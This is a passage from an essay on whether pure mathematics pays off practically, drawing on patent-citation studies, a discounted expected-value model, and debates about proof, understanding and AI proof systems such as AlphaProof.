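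Patents allow a rough count. Applicants must list earlier work relevant to their inventions, which sometimes includes research papers. In 2017 Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University published "The Dual Frontier" in *Science*, linking nearly 5 million US patents from 1976 to 2015 with 32 million papers from 1945 to 2013. They gave a paper a distance of 1 if a patent cites it. A paper that no patent cites has a distance of 2 if a paper at distance 1 cites it, and so on.

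*The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (Madhusoodanan, 2017) reports that 80% of papers cited at least once had a chain of citations leading to a later patent, and 61% of patents had a chain leading back to a paper. Mathematics was the field that patents were least likely to cite directly, though it had substantial indirect links to them. Direct citation was uncommon in every field. ERC (2023), a report on patents that draw on work funded by the European Research Council, says that patents directly cited around 10% of the papers in Ahmadpoor and Jones's data.

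The 80% figure is less impressive than it looks, because chains of citations branch quickly. Suppose that patents directly cite only 1 in 100 papers in some field, that ten later papers cite each paper, and that citations are otherwise random. Each paper then has 111 chances of a link within three steps: itself, the ten papers that cite it, and the 100 papers that cite those. The probability that patents cite none of the 111 is 0.99^111, or about 33%, so about 67% of the papers would have a link even though patents directly cite only 1%. Real citations cluster by subject, so this is only an illustration, but a chain of three or four citations is weak evidence that an inventor needed the mathematics in the last paper.

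Even a patent's direct citation of a paper can be weak evidence that the invention drew on that paper. Dorta-González, Rodríguez-Caro and Dorta-González (2025), in *Linking Science and Industry*, review earlier work and report that only 24% of the academic papers cited on the front pages of patents also appear in the main text. Patent examiners add some of the references.

Patent data also miss a great deal of real use. The works of Fermat, Euler, Riemann, Radon, Galois and Boole all appeared before 1945, so none could be in Ahmadpoor and Jones's sample. An engineer who learned about finite fields from a textbook has no reason to cite Galois. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, observes that physicists and engineers use the concepts, equations and methods of mathematics but rarely care about exact theorems, and even less about proofs. If so,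 paper citations are a poor measure of their use of mathematics.

The same limits apply to estimates of how long discoveries take to become useful. Patents came about six years on average after the papers they cited directly, and indirect links usually formed within 20 years. Jones concluded that discoveries become useful in "a couple of decades, not 50 or 100 years". But the data span only 70 years from the first paper to the last patent, so they could not include a gap as long as the 130 years between Galois's work and Reed-Solomon codes.

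Later studies have mostly found lower rates of direct citation. *The citation impact of social sciences and humanities upon patentable technology* (2020) reports a rate of 2.7% for papers from 2008 to 2017 in all fields, although many of those papers had had little time to be cited in a patent. The European Research Council traced 172,683 papers from its grants and found that patents cited 7.45% of them. The rate was about 12% in the life sciences and 6.58% in the physical sciences and engineering, the division that includes mathematics. Researchers on about 10% of the projects reported patents of their own, but other patents cited work from more than 40%. Most of the use recorded in patents is therefore by people other than the original researchers, which fits the historical pattern.

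Mathematics again comes last in the 2025 study by Dorta-González and colleagues, which compared six fields using 117,590 papers published between 2014 and 2023. After adjustment for other differences, mathematics papers had about 1.1 fewer patent citations than genetics papers, and the average across the sample was 1.89. The study included only papers cited by at least one patent, so it cannot show what share of mathematics papers patents cite.

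Research that other researchers value does seem more likely to find practical use. Yin, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Science as a Public Good*, found that 10.5% of the papers that patents cite are among the 1% most cited in their field and year, about ten times what chance would give. The pattern held, to varying degrees, in every field they examined. This may simply be because inventors come across famous papers more easily. Still, the result gives some reassurance to funders who rely on mathematicians to judge which work is important.

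The premise therefore holds in a modest form. Patents directly cite a few per cent of papers across the sciences, and probably a smaller share in mathematics, while an unknown amount of older mathematics is used without being cited. This shows that the famous cases are not freak exceptions, but it does not support the common impression that most pure mathematics eventually turns out to be useful.

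### Whether users would have found the mathematics anyway

Cormack and Hounsfield developed CT scanning without knowing of Radon's formula. Hounsfield did not use Cormack's method either. His first scanner reconstructed its picture by solving a large set of simultaneous equations. If Radon had never written his paper, patients would probably have had CT scans at about the same time.

Quantum mechanics is an intermediate case. In the summer of 1925 the physicist Werner Heisenberg was trying to calculate the light that atoms give off, and found himself multiplying arrays of numbers by a rule under which A × B could differ from B × A, which troubled him. His professor, Max Born, recognised it as the rule for multiplying matrices, which mathematicians had studied since the 1850s and which Born had learned as a student. Heisenberg had worked out the rule himself, but not the theory that went with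 it. Having that theory ready let Born, Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan set out a general form of quantum mechanics within months.

Einstein depended much more heavily on existing mathematics. By 1912 he wanted equations for gravity that would keep the same form in any coordinates for space and time. Ordinary calculus was not enough, because the rates of change it computes depend partly on how the coordinate lines bend. Christoffel had found the correction terms in 1869, and by 1901 Ricci and Levi-Civita had turned them into a complete method of calculation.

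That method greatly narrowed the search. Riemann's measure of curvature has 20 independent components in four dimensions, too many to match the ten coefficients that describe gravity. Ricci had found a way to combine the 20 into ten. Einstein and Grossmann considered Ricci's version in 1912 and 1913, and rejected it because they wrongly thought it could not reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity. Einstein returned to it in November 1915 and used it to account for a discrepancy of 43 arcseconds a century in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had been unable to explain. In 1912 he had told the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld that he had gained great respect for mathematics, whose subtler parts he had previously regarded as a luxury.

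Even in Einstein's case, someone might eventually have reached general relativity without Riemann's geometry. From the 1950s, physicists including Richard Feynman derived Einstein's equations by a different route, starting from flat space and a force that acts on its own energy. But they were working decades later and knew the answer they were looking for. It is reasonable to call the geometry indispensable to Einstein, if that means he could not have finished in 1915 without it.

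The difference between Cormack's case and Einstein's is probably the amount of work the mathematics required. Cormack needed the solution to one equation, which a capable physicist could find. Einstein needed a theory that several mathematicians had taken nearly half a century to build. By this measure, Rivest and his colleagues could have rediscovered Fermat's little theorem in an afternoon, since its proof fits in a paragraph.

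Rivest, Shamir and Adleman believed that RSA was secure because mathematicians had long failed to find a fast way of factoring. They could not have reproduced that record themselves in 1977, since it came from three centuries of attempts made out of curiosity. But most of those attempts came before computers, so the record is weaker evidence of security than its length suggests.

The argument from later usefulness is therefore stronger for large, connected theories than for single results. When users could have rebuilt the mathematics themselves, the practical benefit of the earlier work is only the time it saved them, so crediting it with the whole value of the technology that uses it overstates its value.

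### Why abstract mathematics should fit the world

In 1960 the physicist Eugene Wigner published a lecture called *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences*. He thought people invent the concepts of advanced mathematics largely to show their ingenuity and sense of beauty, and he could not see why physics should need the same concepts.

Wigner was most impressed by laws that proved far more accurate than the evidence that had suggested them. Newton could check his law of gravitation only to within about 4%, but it turned out to be accurate to better than one part in a million. Physicists adopted matrix mechanics because it worked for a few simple, idealised problems, and Pauli then applied it successfully to the hydrogen atom. Helium, which has two electrons, was a harder test because it lay well outside the problems from which Heisenberg had drawn his rules. Calculations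 of its lowest energy level agreed with measurement to within the experimental error of one part in ten million. Wigner called the fit between mathematics and physics "a wonderful gift which we neither understand nor deserve". He also admitted that a close fit does not prove a theory true, since some theories that physicists know to be false give remarkably accurate answers.

The puzzle matters for the argument from later usefulness because a pattern that nobody can explain might stop. The most common reply is that mathematics and physics were never as separate as Wigner suggested. The historian Ivor Grattan-Guinness argued in 2008 that Wigner largely ignored the influence of science on mathematics. Mathematicians developed much of their subject to deal with physical problems, and later built new theories by analogy with the ones that had worked, so it is not very surprising that the results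 suit physics. In his lecture, for example, Riemann was asking what measurement could reveal about real space. Klainerman makes a related point about the present, citing the mathematician Henri Poincaré's view that nature supplies questions mathematicians would never have thought of, and so keeps them from going round in circles.

The mathematician Richard Hamming had offered four partial explanations in 1980:

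- People find what their methods allow them to find. Hamming used the astronomer Arthur Eddington's story of men who fish with a net and conclude that the sea contains no fish below a certain size.
- People choose the mathematics to suit the problem. When single numbers could not describe forces, physicists turned to vectors, and when vectors were not enough they turned to tensors, which are what Ricci's method works with.
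- Mathematics deals with only a small part of human experience, and has little to offer on justice or beauty.
- Evolution may have favoured people who could follow a chain of reasoning.

Hamming himself did not think these four explanations were enough, even together. He pointed out that science is at most about 200 generations old, too little time for evolution to have adapted anyone to it. His second explanation is the strongest, but it explains only why people can usually find some mathematics that roughly fits. Someone can always pick a curve that passes near the points on a graph. It is much less common for the curve to go on predicting new points to one part in ten million, the kind of accuracy that puzzled Wigner.

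Most of the famous cases do not raise Wigner's puzzle of why mathematics describes the physical world so well. People designed RSA, Reed-Solomon codes and computer circuits so that the mathematics would hold exactly. For Euler's theorem to apply to RSA, engineers only had to build a machine that multiplies whole numbers and takes remainders. The scope for this kind of use grows as more of the economy comes to consist of software.

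Mathematics has a less consistent record outside physics and computing. Israel Gelfand, a mathematician who spent years working on biology, is often credited with saying that the ineffectiveness of mathematics in biology is even more unreasonable than its effectiveness in physics. Economists have also disputed how well mathematics works in their field. Vela Velupillai argues that mathematical economics rests on assumptions with no economic justification, while Sergio Focardi and Frank Fabozzi reply that models of something people made, such as a market, can only be moderately accurate.

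Leonard Adleman, one of the three inventors of RSA, is more hopeful about biology. He thinks that each science becomes mathematical once people understand its central questions well enough, as physics did around the Renaissance and chemistry did after John Dalton's atomic theory. In his view, biology reached that point in the 1990s, because DNA stores information as a string of four letters.

Biology had found some use for mathematics long before that, including some of Hardy's. In 1908 a geneticist asked him why a dominant trait does not gradually take over a population. Suppose that a gene has two versions, which make up fractions p and q of all the copies, and that people choose partners without regard to it. In the next generation, a fraction p² of people will have two copies of the first version, 2pq will have one of each, and q² will have two copies of the second. These fractions, which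 are 81%, 18% and 1% when p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, stay the same in every later generation. Geneticists still use the rule as a baseline. Hardy remarked that it needed only mathematics of the multiplication-table type, which he would later have classed as trivial.

History therefore gives good reason to expect further uses from mathematics that developed close to physics or computing. For mathematics without such links, the expectation rests on the fact that some predictions of uselessness, including Hardy's about number theory, were wrong.

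### What a single result might be worth

A funder has to weigh a small chance of a large benefit a long time from now against a cost today. The standard way of doing this is to multiply the benefit by its probability and then discount it for the delay:

value today = p × B ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here p is the chance that the result leads to a practical use, B is the benefit if it does, t is the delay in years and r is the discount rate. At 3% a year, a benefit of $9.18 in 75 years is worth about $1 today, because a dollar invested now would grow to about that amount.

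Suppose that a result has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a benefit of $10 billion after 75 years. Multiplying the two gives $10 million, and dividing by 9.18 gives about $1.1 million. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for mathematics. Changing one of them at a time, and leaving the others alone, gives the following:

| Input changed | Value today |
|---|---|
| None | $1.09 million |
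| Chance of 1 in 100 | $10.9 million |
| Chance of 1 in 10,000 | $109,000 |
| Benefit of $100 billion | $10.9 million |
| Benefit of $1 billion | $109,000 |
| Delay of 25 years | $4.8 million |
| Delay of 150 years | $119,000 |
| Discount rate of 1% | $4.7 million |
| Discount rate of 5% | $258,000 |

The estimated value is proportional to both the chance and the benefit, so a tenfold error in either makes the answer wrong by a factor of ten. The effect of delay compounds. At a 3% discount rate, the 214 years between Euler's theorem and RSA would divide the value of the result by about 560, leaving about $18,000. The stories that people find most striking, in which an idea goes unused for centuries, are therefore the least persuasive examples of pure mathematics as an investment.

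Uncertainty about the discount rate has the opposite effect. The economist Martin Weitzman pointed out in 1998 that someone unsure of the right rate should average the present values at each possible rate, not the rates. If 1% and 5% are equally likely to be right, the present values are $4.7 million and $258,000, and their average, about $2.5 million, is more than twice the value at a steady 3%.

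The chance of 1 in 1,000 is probably too high for an average paper. Mathematicians publish roughly 100,000 papers a year, so at those odds each year's papers would eventually lead to 100 benefits of $10 billion each. That adds up to $1 trillion, or nearly 1% of the world's current annual output. This is possible, but it is a lot to credit to one subject, especially since the known uses draw mainly on old and fairly elementary mathematics.

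A low average could include a few enormous successes. A 1 in 100,000 chance of a $1 trillion benefit has the same expected value as a 1 in 1,000 chance of $10 billion, and no historical record is good enough for us to tell the two apart. Some evidence suggests that the value is concentrated in a few successes. Watzinger, Krieger and Schnitzer found that patents closer to science are more likely to have extreme values, with both greater risk and greater reward. If the value is concentrated this way, a funder who backs only a few results should expect no practical return, and the estimate makes sense only for someone who can support thousands of them and wait.

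The largest correction comes from the possibility that users would have developed the mathematics themselves. Suppose that without the earlier result they would have gained the same $10 billion benefit five years later. The result is then worth the difference between receiving the benefit after 75 years and after 80, which is about $150,000 instead of $1.1 million. If the chance of any use is also lowered to 1 in 10,000, the value falls to $15,000.

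If a result costs $100,000, mostly in salary, the return is about $11 per dollar spent under the original estimate and $1.50 under the version with a five-year head start. An applied project that costs $1 million and has a 1 in 20 chance of a $100 million benefit in ten years would return about $3.70 per dollar. Pure mathematics therefore does better than the applied project if users would have been stuck without it, but worse if they would have caught up in five years.

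## The difference between verifying a theorem and understanding it

Verifying a theorem means establishing that its proof is correct, whether a person or a program does it. A programmer who uses RSA can rely on verification, needing to know only that Euler's theorem is true. Einstein needed to understand how Ricci's methods worked, because he had to adapt them to gravity and choose between several possible equations. Most proofs that people write offer some verification and some understanding, so the difference is easiest to see in a theorem with two proofs.

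### One theorem, two proofs

The first n odd numbers add up to n². For example, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16, which is 4².

One proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n² is a short calculation. The statement is true for n = 1, because 1 = 1². If it is true for some n, then adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)², so it is also true for n + 1. Repeating this step reaches every whole number. A referee would accept this proof, and in Lean a tactic can do the algebra. But the calculation starts from the answer, n², without showing how anyone would think of it, so a reader can check every line and still not see why adding odd numbers gives a square.

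The other proof arranges the odd numbers as layers of a square. In this picture each digit is a dot, and dots in the same layer have the same digit:

```
4 4 4 4
3 3 3 4
2 2 3 4
1 2 3 4
```

The layers have 1, 3, 5 and 7 dots. To turn a square with n dots on each side into the next larger square, you add n dots along the top, n down the right and 1 in the corner. That makes 2n + 1, which is the next odd number.

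Someone who has seen this can work out new results. Starting from a 1 by 2 rectangle and adding layers in the same way shows that the first n even numbers add up to n(n + 1). Enlarging a cube of side n by one block in each direction takes three faces of n² blocks, three edges of n blocks and one corner, so adding up 1, 7, 19, 37 and so on always gives a cube. The first four add up to 64, which is 4³. Someone who had only the calculation could check these results but would have no obvious way of finding them.

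A reader who looks for the picture can find it in the algebra, where 2n is the two sides and 1 is the corner. Whether a proof gives understanding therefore depends partly on the reader.

### Thurston and the field that emptied

The geometer William Thurston wrote the best-known defence of understanding in 1994. He was replying to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had warned against mathematics that rests on intuition and partial arguments and had used his work as an example. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote his reply often forget he was defending himself.

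In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding, and rejected the idea that their progress consists of proving theorems. He remarked that people new to computers may print out the first 10,000 primes and then realize they didn't want the list. He thought they wanted understanding, and that the same wish led to the controversy over the computer proof of the four-colour theorem.

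One of Thurston's examples was the derivative, which measures how fast one quantity changes with another. He listed seven ways of thinking about it, including the slope of a curve, the speed of a moving object and how a curve looks under an ever more powerful microscope. He remembered learning each as something new and then having to reconcile it with the others. He noted that the differences between them start to disappear once someone translates them into precise definitions.

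His evidence came from his own career. As a young mathematician he worked on foliations, which divide a space into layers that fit together smoothly, like the pages of a book. He quickly proved several major theorems, including one that determines which spaces have a foliation. Within a couple of years other mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising students to avoid it. Some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field.

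Thurston thought good questions remained, and he attributed the exodus partly to his papers. They relied on background that few readers shared, so students found the key proofs hard to learn. He had also misjudged his colleagues by assuming that they wanted answers, when they wanted to understand the subject for themselves and needed theorems of their own to prove.

When Thurston turned to three-dimensional spaces, he conjectured that all of them have a certain kind of geometric structure, and proved it for a large class. This time he concentrated on teaching the background, and every couple of months he sent course notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. At a workshop in 1980, he found that he could explain some parts of the proof to topologists in two minutes but needed an hour for analysts, and that the reverse was true of other parts. The subject flourished, and other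 people published their own proofs. Grigori Perelman proved the full conjecture in 2002 and 2003 by a different method, as Thurston had expected somebody would.

This account can't establish what caused the exodus, because it is one man's memory of two subjects that differed in more than how he wrote about them. It does show that correct theorems were not enough to keep people in a field.

In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn praised Thurston's essay but complained that it avoided the need for a reliable written record. They had a point, which Thurston had partly conceded when he wrote that people sometimes want an accepted result only so that they can quote and rely on it, as the RSA programmer does.

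### The Standard View of proof

Philosophers use "informal proof" for any proof written in the ordinary mixture of prose and symbols, however careful it is. According to a theory called the Standard View, an informal proof is correct because somebody could turn it into a formal one.

The philosopher Jeremy Avigad holds that judging a proof correct amounts to judging that a formal proof exists and that enough work would produce it. *Reliability of mathematical inference* (Avigad, 2019) starts from the difficulty that formal proofs are long and fragile. Someone who gets 99.9% of steps right has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 of them without an error, yet mathematicians are far more reliable than that. Part of his answer is that informal methods tolerate small errors, which are usually easy to repair. A good informal proof also tends to have many possible formal versions, any of which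 is enough.

Hamami (2019), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, reconstructs a stricter view, on which a proof is rigorous if and only if someone could translate it into a formal proof by routine steps. Actual translations suggest that "routine" is too strong. DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, compared the informal proof of Marton's conjecture with the Lean version by Tao and colleagues. The informal proof has about 13,000 words and 17 labelled statements, while the Lean version has at least 910 declarations. Each declaration may be routine, but somebody had to decide which ones to write.

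An advantage of the Standard View is that it explains why mathematicians nearly always end up agreeing about which proofs work. If a formal proof exists, they are agreeing on a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

But the view is ambiguous, as DeDeo and Duede show with a faulty version of Euclid's proof. It multiplies together all the numbers up to the supposed largest prime, adds 1, and concludes that the result must be prime. This is wrong, since taking 5 as the largest prime gives 121, which is 11 × 11. Yet there is a correct Lean proof that there are infinitely many primes. If any formal proof of the theorem were enough, the faulty argument would pass. A formal proof supports a particular argument only if it follows that argument's steps.

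This matters most when a theorem has a clumsy proof that everyone trusts and an elegant one that nobody has checked. A formal proof that doesn't use the elegant idea adds nothing, because people already knew the theorem was true. Similarly, a Lean version of the calculation for odd numbers does not test the argument from the picture.

The formal statement can also be wrong. DeDeo and Duede recount an early attempt to formalise quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about primes and square numbers, in the proof assistant Isabelle. The steps followed the informal proof, but the definition of "prime" mistakenly excluded every number, so the theorem applied to none.

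### Rav's oracle

In 1999 the mathematician Yehuda Rav imagined that every mathematician had a machine on their desk, PYTHIAGORA, that reported only whether any properly stated proposition was true. No such machine is possible, because Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can decide every mathematical question. Rav knew this, but he wanted to find out what mathematicians would lose if they had one.

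Rav thought mathematicians would lose mathematics if an oracle could tell them whether any conjecture was true. In his view, the essence of mathematics is inventing methods and concepts, which people do while looking for proofs. His example was Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody had proved it, but the attempts had produced a great deal of number theory, including sieve methods, which estimate how many numbers remain after removing the multiples of various primes. Zhang's 2013 proof about gaps between primes also used a sieve. An oracle that confirmed both Goldbach's conjecture and the twin prime conjecture would have removed the main reason for developing sieve methods.

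An oracle that correctly answered yes-or-no mathematical questions would be extremely useful to engineers, even if it gave no proofs or explanations. Someone trying to break a 617-digit RSA key could ask it whether the key has a factor greater than 1 and no greater than some number m, then raise or lower m according to the answer. Each question would halve the range, so about 1,024 questions would find the smaller prime. An engineer with a circuit of six contacts could ask whether any circuit with five would do the same job.

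The oracle's usefulness would be limited, though, because it would answer only the questions people know how to ask. Einstein in 1907 could not have asked which combination of Riemann's quantities described gravity, because he did not yet know that he needed them. Most of the famous cases of pure mathematics proving useful later involved a concept, which a verdict of "true" or "false" does not provide. Engineers would benefit greatly from the oracle right away, but might eventually run short of new questions.

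Rav was probably too quick to conclude that the search for proofs would stop. Gauss published six proofs of quadratic reciprocity, though he could hardly have doubted the theorem after the first. People who want to know why a theorem holds still have work to do once they know that it does. The bigger threat is to the system of credit Thurston described, in which mathematicians earn jobs and reputations by being first to settle a question. An oracle would make that achievement worthless, even though nobody would understand the answers any better.

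Enayat (2026) observes in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* that AI systems, unlike the oracle, can supply a proof as well as a verdict. The methods that Rav feared losing may therefore be in the output, if somebody can extract them.

### Correct proofs without value, and valuable mistakes

In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026), the philosopher James Weatherall and the mathematician Jesse Wolfson side with Rav and go further. They say a proof has epistemic value if it is well suited to the jobs proofs do in mathematics, such as showing why something is true and leading to new ideas. They call a proof formally correct if someone can translate it into a formal system, and argue that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for epistemic value.

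Verifying a theorem does not establish its value. A correct theorem may be trivial, or may concern structures unconnected to anything else that people study. Even an interesting theorem may have a proof that no human can follow, and Weatherall and Wolfson deny that such a proof contributes to what mathematicians are doing. They overstate the case, since they allow that merely knowing a theorem is true can help to prove others. That is a contribution, although a smaller one than an explanation.

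Weatherall and Wolfson give three arguments that formal correctness is not necessary. The first is that no single formal system can be the test for every good proof. Gödel showed that, if the ordinary axioms of arithmetic are consistent, no proof of their consistency can use those axioms alone. When Gerhard Gentzen proved their consistency in the 1930s, he had to use a principle that goes beyond them. But a defender of the Standard View can allow more than one system, and Weatherall and Wolfson doubt that anyone could produce an accepted proof that no system could formalise.

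They also observe that mathematicians almost never settle a dispute by formalising the argument. This was historically fair but is becoming less so. In 2020 Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of a theorem whose proof he was not completely sure of, and a team led by Johan Commelin finished it in Lean in 2022.

Their last argument is the most original. Some mistaken proofs, they say, have done more for mathematics than most correct ones:

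- In 1895 Henri Poincaré launched algebraic topology, which uses algebra to study shapes, in a paper full of errors. He followed it with five supplements. At one point he claimed that a three-dimensional space must be a sphere if a certain algebraic record of its holes matches the sphere's. He then found a counterexample, a space that people can build in the imagination by gluing together opposite faces of a solid dodecahedron. It contains loops that cannot shrink to a point, which the record fails to detect. So he asked whether a space in which every loop does shrink must be a sphere. This is the Poincaré conjecture, and work on it and related questions occupied topologists for a century, until Perelman's proof.
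- In 1938 Lev Pontryagin published a wrong calculation about the ways of wrapping one sphere around another of lower dimension. The work that followed gave topologists a construction that now carries his name and René Thom's.
- Solomon Lefschetz's work on the shapes that polynomial equations define was a starting point for Hodge theory, now a large part of geometry. Mathematicians used to joke that he "never stated a false theorem nor gave a correct proof".
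- Gottlob Frege was about to publish the last volume of his attempt to derive arithmetic from logic when Bertrand Russell wrote to him with a contradiction. Frege's rules allowed a set of all the sets that are not members of themselves, and this set is a member of itself exactly when it is not. The repairs led to modern set theory, and to the questions about formal systems that Gödel and Turing answered.

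Weatherall and Wolfson chose these stories because they turned out well, and nobody has counted the mistakes that led to no progress. The famous cases of later usefulness have the same weakness. In each story, progress also depended on somebody noticing the mistake. Poincaré's false claim became fruitful when he found the counterexample, so checking helped make the error valuable.

Defenders of the Standard View can reply that a "proof" is by definition an argument that succeeds, so a mistaken argument is not a proof, however inspiring. The view is only about how proofs justify believing a theorem, and its defenders can accept that proofs have other purposes. Avigad does accept this, and thinks the features that make a proof easy to understand also help people judge whether a formal version exists.

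Weatherall and Wolfson grant much of this, including that mathematicians ultimately need correct arguments, but they think the view gets the order of explanation backwards. Logicians designed formal systems to model the reasoning that mathematicians already trusted. If a convincing proof fitted no existing system, they expect that logicians would build a new system. Rejecting the proof instead would be like concluding that Mercury's orbit is wrong because it departs from Newton's predictions.

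Both sides agree that a formal proof of a correctly stated theorem is an excellent reason to believe the theorem, but may explain nothing. The remaining dispute is mostly about why proofs are reliable.

### Concepts that suit human minds

If understanding is something people have, what counts as a good explanation may depend on how human minds work. The number theorist and Fields medalist Akshay Venkatesh explored this by comparing his own solution to a problem with that of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean.

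The problem comes from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It asks for all positive whole numbers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of a^n + b and b^n + a is the same for every large enough n. The only solution is a = b = 1, which makes both numbers 2 for every n.

In *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, Venkatesh describes starting as number theorists usually do, by looking at remainders on division by a prime p. This led him to suspect that primes dividing ab + 1 would cause trouble. He showed that no odd prime divides ab + 1, so it had to be a power of 2, and then used remainders on division by 4 to finish.

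AlphaProof worked directly with remainders on division by ab + 1 itself. With a = 2 and b = 3, ab + 1 is 7. When n = 5, 2^n + 3 and 3^n + 2 are 35 and 245, which are both multiples of 7. Both are again multiples of 7 when n = 11, 17 and so on. When n = 6 they are 67 and 731, and neither is a multiple of 7, so the greatest common divisor keeps changing.

The same thing happens in general. Euler's theorem gives a power k for which a^k and b^k both leave remainder 1 on division by ab + 1. The product of a and −b also leaves remainder 1, because −ab = 1 − (ab + 1). So a^(k−1) leaves the same remainder as −b, which makes a^(k−1) + b a multiple of ab + 1, and the same is true with a and b swapped. The common divisor is therefore a multiple of ab + 1 whenever n is one less than a multiple of k. If it eventually stops changing, it must also be a multiple of ab + 1 when n is a large multiple of k.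 For those n, the two numbers leave the same remainders as 1 + b and 1 + a, so ab + 1 divides both 1 + b and 1 + a. That is possible only if a and b are both 1.

Dividing by ab + 1 deals at once with all the primes that Venkatesh considered separately. He had good reason to prefer primes, because the remainders on division by a prime form one of Galois's finite fields, in which people can divide and take logarithms much as they learned to at school. Some of those habits fail with other divisors. In an early version of his solution, Venkatesh divided where the rules did not allow it, and noticed only when he wrote the argument down. He concludes that arithmetic with a prime stands out to mathematicians because it suits human psychology, and sees no particular reason why it should suit AlphaProof.

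Human minds may influence which concepts people notice first, but some of those concepts would be useful to anything that calculates. Finite fields are an example, because Reed-Solomon codes need division to work whether a person or a chip does the arithmetic.

Venkatesh has a starker example of a proof that does not suit people. A group is the structure that mathematicians use to describe symmetry, and textbooks define it with several short rules. William McCune used a program called OTTER to prove that one equation is enough:

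x · (y · (((z · z⁻¹) · (u · y)⁻¹) · x))⁻¹ = u

Anyone who knows the usual rules for groups can confirm by cancelling terms that every group satisfies the equation. OTTER proved the harder converse, that the equation implies all the usual rules, in about 30 lines. A reader cannot see how each line follows from the one before, and breaking the steps into smaller ones makes the proof unmanageably long.

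Venkatesh expects machines to change which concepts people bother to develop, because both concepts and machines save mental effort. He once built an elaborate theory to find out whether a single number was positive or negative, and says he would not have made the effort if a machine could have told him. If many people make that choice, they will get more answers but develop fewer of the concepts that later users have tended to borrow.

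### What would count as understanding in an AI system

Whether an AI system can understand a proof depends on what understanding is. If understanding is a conscious experience, nobody knows how to test a machine for it. If it is a set of abilities, such as explaining a result, adapting it and using its ideas elsewhere, people can test for those abilities, as teachers already do when they ask students to do more than repeat a proof.

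For the Olympiad problem, the tests might include the following:

- **Explaining the idea.** The system should be able to say that ab + 1 works because it makes −b the reciprocal of a, and that the rest is routine.
- **Adapting the proof.** Suppose that the numbers are a^n − b and b^n − a instead. The right divisor is now ab − 1, and the answer changes, because every pair in which a or b is 1 now works.
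- **Finding a mistake.** Given a version that divides where the rules do not allow it, as Venkatesh's did, the system should identify the faulty step.
- **Using the idea elsewhere.** It should recognise when a similar choice of divisor would help with a problem that looks different.

The examples have to be new to the system, since it could have memorised the answers to old ones. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees, and many people who can follow the original solution would fail some of the tests. A correct Lean proof is evidence only of the ability to find a proof. DeDeo and Duede note that AlphaProof's formal proofs of Euclid's theorem are valid but do not clearly follow the steps a person might take.

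Weatherall and Wolfson would not accept that passing such tests made a system a mathematician. They argue that no simulation of mathematical writing can substitute for reasoning about mathematics, and that AI-generated text is "essentially sterile" until a mathematician engages with it. Part of their argument describes language models as predicting words from existing text. That description leaves out systems such as AlphaProof, which also learned from whether its proofs passed a checker.

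Their stronger point is about whose understanding matters. Thurston measured success by whether people could think more clearly, and by that measure a system that understood everything but taught nobody would have achieved nothing. Weatherall and Wolfson accept that AI-written textbooks, lectures and question sessions could help mathematicians as a good teacher does. For people, then, the most important of these abilities is explaining, and the best test of an explanation is whether readers can adapt the proof themselves.

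## Verified proofs that nobody understands

In 1976, a computer helped to prove the four-colour theorem, and mathematicians had to decide for the first time what to make of a correct proof that no person could read. Some of the proofs that computers and AI systems have produced since then are much easier to follow than others.

### The four-colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie was colouring a map of English counties and noticed that he could give neighbouring counties different colours using only four. He wondered whether four colours were enough for every map. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that they are, as long as each region is in one piece and regions that touch only at a point don't count as neighbours.

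Their argument turns the map into a network, with a dot for each region and a line between each pair of neighbours. They assume that some maps need five colours, take one with as few regions as possible, and aim to show that this smallest counterexample cannot exist. Adding lines never makes a network easier to colour, so they can also assume that every gap between the lines is a triangle.

Each dot gets a score of 6 minus the number of lines that meet there. Euler's formula implies that the scores always add up to 12, so at least one dot must have a positive score and therefore five neighbours or fewer.

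If a dot has three neighbours, removing it leaves a map smaller than the smallest counterexample, so four colours are enough for that map. The neighbours use at most three of them, so the dot can go back in a colour they don't use.

In 1879 Alfred Kempe found a way to deal with four neighbours. Suppose they are red, blue, green and yellow, in that order around the missing dot. If no trail of red and green dots connects the red neighbour to the green one, red and green can be swapped along every such trail from the red neighbour, which frees red for the missing dot. If a trail does connect them, it forms a loop with the missing dot that separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. Blue and yellow can then be swapped on the blue neighbour's side only, which frees blue.

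Kempe thought that similar swaps would work for five neighbours, but Percy Heawood showed in 1890 that two swaps can interfere with each other. Appel and Haken got round this by looking at clusters of dots, called configurations, instead of single dots. They needed a list of configurations with two properties:

- Every smallest counterexample contains at least one of them. To show this, Appel and Haken moved the scores between nearby dots according to fixed rules. The total is still 12, so some dot still has a positive score, and they went through the cases by hand to show that a listed configuration must be close to any such dot.
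- No smallest counterexample can contain any of them. For each configuration, a computer went through the ways of colouring the ring of dots around it and confirmed that the colouring could always be completed, sometimes after swaps like Kempe's. The largest rings had 14 dots, which have 199,291 essentially different colourings.

The published list had nearly 1,500 configurations, and the computer took about 1,200 hours.

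In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians had always been able to go through a proof from beginning to end. Nobody could do that with the computer-assisted proof of the four color theorem, so in his view belief in the theorem rested partly on a computer experiment. He accepted the theorem but thought that doing so changed the meaning of "proof". Paul Teller replied in 1980 that going through a proof is how people check it, and isn't part of what makes it a proof.

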